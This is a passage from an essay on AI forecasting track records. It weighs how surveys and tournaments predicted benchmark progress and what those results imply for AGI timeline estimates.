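It might be more accurate to count four episodes: Minerva in 2022, the models that mastered school and university tests over the next three years, the reasoning models that followed o3 in 2025, and the coding agents of early 2026. Progress beat most forecasts in three of them. With the 2025 reasoning models, it roughly matched the benchmark forecasts of an unusually bullish group. Four flips of a fair coin give at least three heads about 31% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that forecasters will underestimate progress next time. The size of some misses is stronger evidence, especially for the Olympiad result, which superforecasters had given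 a 2.3% chance.

### From benchmarks to AGI dates

AI Digest also asked its respondents when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Those who said after 2030 did very slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who said 2030 or earlier, with average scores of 0.059 and −0.014 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

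The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date was 2030. Respondents who expected a later date were about as accurate on the same benchmarks, so the results support later dates as well as they support 2030, although the AI Futures Project notes that they would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030.

Near-term results can favour one timeline over another only if people with different timelines predict different results. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible, one who says 2030 and one who says 2050, and AI then reaches a certain benchmark score. If both had given that a 70% chance, they remain equally credible. If the 2030 forecaster had given it 70% and the 2050 forecaster 35%, the 2030 forecaster becomes twice as credible as the other.

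In AI Digest's survey, people with shorter timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But according to Epoch AI, a crucial disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, is over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. Someone who shares Erdil's view could predict every score correctly and still expect AGI to take decades. Revenue and measured speedups in real work are better tests of that disagreement. Revenue grew faster than even the bullish respondents expected, which counts somewhat against the view that benchmark gains don't translate into usefulness.

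AI Digest's comparison also covers a narrow range of timelines. Ninety percent of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so most of those with "longer" timelines still expected it before the median date in the latest AI Impacts survey. The comparison is therefore a weak test of the views of people who expect it in 2060.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and the risks they saw by 2100 were all close to zero. The long-range forecasts were about catastrophes, not AGI dates, and most of the resolved questions weren't about AI, so a link specific to AI could still exist. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, but they call extending track records to long-range questions an open problem.

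In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed ten of her near-term predictions about tasks such as playing video games, planning parties and solving maths problems. She judged in August that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But she does not think this should automatically raise her probability of more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. For example, in August AI had achieved a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad but was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

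One of the tournament's questions will provide a more direct test in 2030. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave this a 9% chance, compared with 1% for superforecasters. If he does, the result will favour the experts, who thought it nine times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups expected that he wouldn't, with the superforecasters at 99% and the experts at 91%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters only slightly.
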